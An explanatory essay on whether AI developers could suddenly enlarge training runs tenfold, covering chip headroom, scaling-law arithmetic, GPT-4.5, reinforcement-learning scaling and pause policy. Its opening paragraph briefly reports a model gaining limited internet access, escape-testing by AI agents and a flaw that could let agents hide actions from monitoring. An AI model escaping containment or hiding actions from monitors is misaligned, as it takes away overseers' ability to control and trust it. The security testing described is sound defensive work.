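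A developer rushing to start a run ten times larger would have less time to look for security flaws, and would probably need that time more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access in September. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape, and they found previously unknown flaws. Separately, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

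### Why the jump happens only once

After a jump, the developer has no second pool of idle or low-priority chips to move into the run. If its later runs use the same share of the world's chips, they grow only as fast as the total stock. The table compares a run that jumps tenfold and then grows 2.5-fold a year with one that grows fivefold a year throughout. Both start from 1% of the world's chips, and sizes are multiples of the run before the jump.

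| Years after the jump | Jump, then 2.5× a year | Its share of chips | Steady 5× a year | Its share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 25 | 10% | 5 | 2% |
| 2 | 63 | 10% | 25 | 4% |
| 3 | 156 | 10% | 125 | 8% |
| 4 | 391 | 10% | 625 | 16% |

The lead halves every year, because 5 divided by 2.5 is 2. The steady run therefore closes a tenfold lead after log 10 / log 2, or 3.3 years. By the same calculation, the lead from a 4.5-fold jump would last 2.2 years, and the lead from a 100-fold jump would last 6.6 years.

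The steady run can't keep this up either, because its share of the world's chips keeps rising. It catches up at the moment that share reaches 10%, about as much of the world's compute as OpenAI could use well in late 2026. To go further it would need a developer with a larger part of the world's chips, or several developers working together. It would need every chip in the world after 6.6 years. (This ignores gains from longer runs, which would put off the limit somewhat.)

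The trend and a sudden jump would both reach the same limit, but the jump would reach it sooner. Epoch AI expected developers to sustain fivefold growth in training compute for only another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their total compute. After that, growth in training compute would have to slow as well.

The table also assumes that the developer permanently keeps the chips on training. If it went back to using them for customers and experiments after 100 days, its next run would have to be smaller than the last. The jump would then produce one unusually large model, followed by a return to the old trend.

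### What ten times the compute buys

Developers judge pretraining by a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of text. Part of the loss is irreducible because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. The best-known formula comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

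**loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28**

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the irreducible loss. If a developer divides its compute optimally between N and D, the other two terms both shrink in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.154. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, and 100 times cuts it by 51%. A 2024 refit of the same experiments gave a somewhat steeper curve, with cuts of 34% and 56%.

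Those percentages apply only to the reducible loss, and little of that is left. For a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about the likely size of the largest in late 2026, the formula gives a total loss of 1.76, of which 0.07 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total by about 1%, to 1.74. Even the 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP run would use over 3,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla, which puts it far outside the range of the data used to fit the formula.

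A 1% fall in loss can still be important, because the probabilities of getting each token right multiply over a long text. Over 1,000 tokens, lowering the loss by 0.02 per token makes the model nearly 500 million times as likely to produce exactly the right text. Similarly, if a task needs 100 correct steps, raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% raises its chance of finishing the task from 37% to 61%.

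Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have nothing to do with the abilities people care about. A slight improvement at predicting every token could lower a model's loss as much as a large improvement at predicting a few difficult tokens in a proof. A model's abilities also depend on what the developer does after pretraining.

Davidson also collected more direct evidence on how abilities grow with compute. Each doubling of training compute added about 300 to 700 points to the rating of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. At that rate, ten times the compute, or 3.3 doublings, would add 1,000 to 2,300 points. The gap between an intermediate amateur and the world's best player is about 2,800 points. Language models improved more slowly. In the papers Davidson looked at, 100 times the compute raised scores on large collections of tests by roughly 10–40%.

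Go is a single game with a clear winner, so the language models are the better guide to general ability. But Davidson relied on a quick look at the language-model papers, and his evidence predates models trained mainly to reason.

The jump can also be compared with everything that improves models in a year. If compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms reduce the compute needed threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A tenfold jump in compute alone then equals log 10 / log 15 years, or about ten months of progress, instead of the 1.4 years it equals when only compute growth is counted. A 100-fold jump equals about 20 months.

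### GPT-4.5

OpenAI has already done one much larger pretraining run, GPT-4.5, with somewhat disappointing results. Epoch AI's estimates of the run's chips and duration imply that it used between 6 and 28 times as much compute as GPT-4, assuming 40% utilisation. GPT-4.5 came out about two years after GPT-4, and growth of five times a year would have given a 25-fold increase over that period. So it was probably a little below trend, and far from a sudden jump.

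Even so, the model was hard to train. Berg and Ho say the run took longer and required much more human effort than OpenAI expected. A developer that tried to increase its training compute tenfold in six months would have far less time to solve such problems, though it could now learn from OpenAI's experience.

The model was clearly better than its predecessors. In the results OpenAI published when it released the model in February 2025, the model answered 71% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 54% for GPT-4o, an earlier model. On competition mathematics it scored 37%, compared with GPT-4o's 9%. But o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason with reinforcement learning, scored 80% and 87% on the same tests. OpenAI had found a much cheaper way to get the abilities these tests measure.

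GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run, and OpenAI stopped offering it to outside software developers that July. A company that increased its training compute tenfold could have the same problem. If it used some of the extra compute to train a model with more parameters, it would need more chips to serve each customer while it was trying to win customers back.

An article in Transformer attributes the pause in larger runs to two temporary causes: companies needed time to build bigger data centres, and they had found cheaper ways to improve performance. The pause therefore doesn't show that pretraining has stopped working. Researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but without an estimate of its compute, nobody outside the company can check that prediction.

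### Larger runs of reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without that training improved by 6 points a year. The trend in total training compute hasn't changed to match, so how developers use their compute seems to matter as much as how much they have.

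OpenAI has also tested a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. In April 2025 it said that its o3 model had used ten times as much compute for training as o1, an earlier reasoning model, and that performance was still improving. On one mathematics competition, the score rose from 74% to 92%, though OpenAI also let o3 think for longer, so the extra training doesn't explain the whole gain. The increase was relatively easy because o1 had used little reinforcement learning. Grok 4 already spent about half its compute on reinforcement learning, so a tenfold increase from there would raise its total compute much more.

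In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases:

**part of the possible gain achieved = 1 / (1 + (M / C)^B)**

C is the compute spent, M is the amount needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The possible gain depends on the training method, so a poor method levels off early no matter how much compute it gets.

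Suppose, for illustration, that B is 1. A developer at 50% of the possible gain would reach 91% with ten times the compute and 99% with 100 times. A developer at 1% would reach 9% and then 50%. A jump therefore helps most when a developer is early on the curve and its method has a high ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, less than a thousandth of what Grok 4's training took, and they measured success on particular kinds of problems. A company with harder tasks might start near the bottom of a new curve. But it would have to write or generate those tasks before the run, and more chips alone wouldn't be enough for that.

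### Pauses and stored headroom

If developers stop enlarging their runs while companies keep buying chips, the headroom grows as fast as the stock. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the headroom grows by 8% in a month and 6.3-fold in two years. Critics of a pause in AI development often make this argument, which they usually call "hardware overhang".

Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, describes a five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities that ends all at once. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year during the ban, the first training run afterward could be 98 times as large as the last run before it without using a larger share of that stock. A developer that also moved its other chips to the run could make it another ten times larger, for a total increase of nearly 1,000-fold.

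A pause can make the first step afterwards larger without making AI more advanced than it would otherwise have been. After a two-year pause, a training run using its old share of chips would be 6.3 times larger than before the pause. With no pause and fivefold annual growth, it would have been 25 times larger. AI Impacts would not count the 6.3-fold step as a discontinuity, since it subtracts the years without progress, but people might still find such a sudden increase hard to deal with.

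Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog replied that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. This objection is fair, and it makes the historical record weak evidence about AI.

People who doubt the overhang argument also expect a pause to reduce demand for chips and so slow the growth of the world's stock. The direct effect would probably be small, because the largest run uses only 1–2% of the world's chips. The indirect effect could be larger if revenue stopped growing because developers had no better models to sell. Developers would also have missed the intermediate runs in which they learn how to train at each new size, so they couldn't safely use all the extra compute as soon as the pause ended.

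The size of the jump would depend on how the pause was designed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests enforcing a temporary pause by making companies spend all their compute on inference. Companies would then keep earning money from their chips and would have good reason to buy more. The pause would be easy to check, but the compute that could later go into training would grow almost as fast as chip production allowed. If the rule ended all at once, all those chips could go into training. A limit that rose in steps would free them for training more slowly.

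Many people at leading AI companies now take the idea of such a pause seriously. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of these companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary.

OpenAI's September pause was too short to test the argument. It began after the incident that month and ended on 1 October, so it could have added at most about 8% to the headroom, and less if other companies kept training larger models. The time since Grok 4 is a better test, though still a poor one. If nobody has done a larger run since then, the headroom has grown about fourfold without any rule against using it, and no developer is known to have made up the difference in one step. That fits the view that developers enlarge runs when doing so is worthwhile,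 not whenever they have room, but a legal pause might leave them much more eager to catch up.

The opposite policy, which Davidson pointed out, would be to use up the headroom now. If the largest run used 10% of the world's chips instead of 1–2%, it could grow at most tenfold on existing chips, compared with 50- to 100-fold today. But this would require someone to carry out most of the jump that the policy is meant to prevent. Davidson also worried that larger runs would alert companies and governments to AI's value. That is less of a concern now that companies spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI, though a much more capable model could still speed them up.
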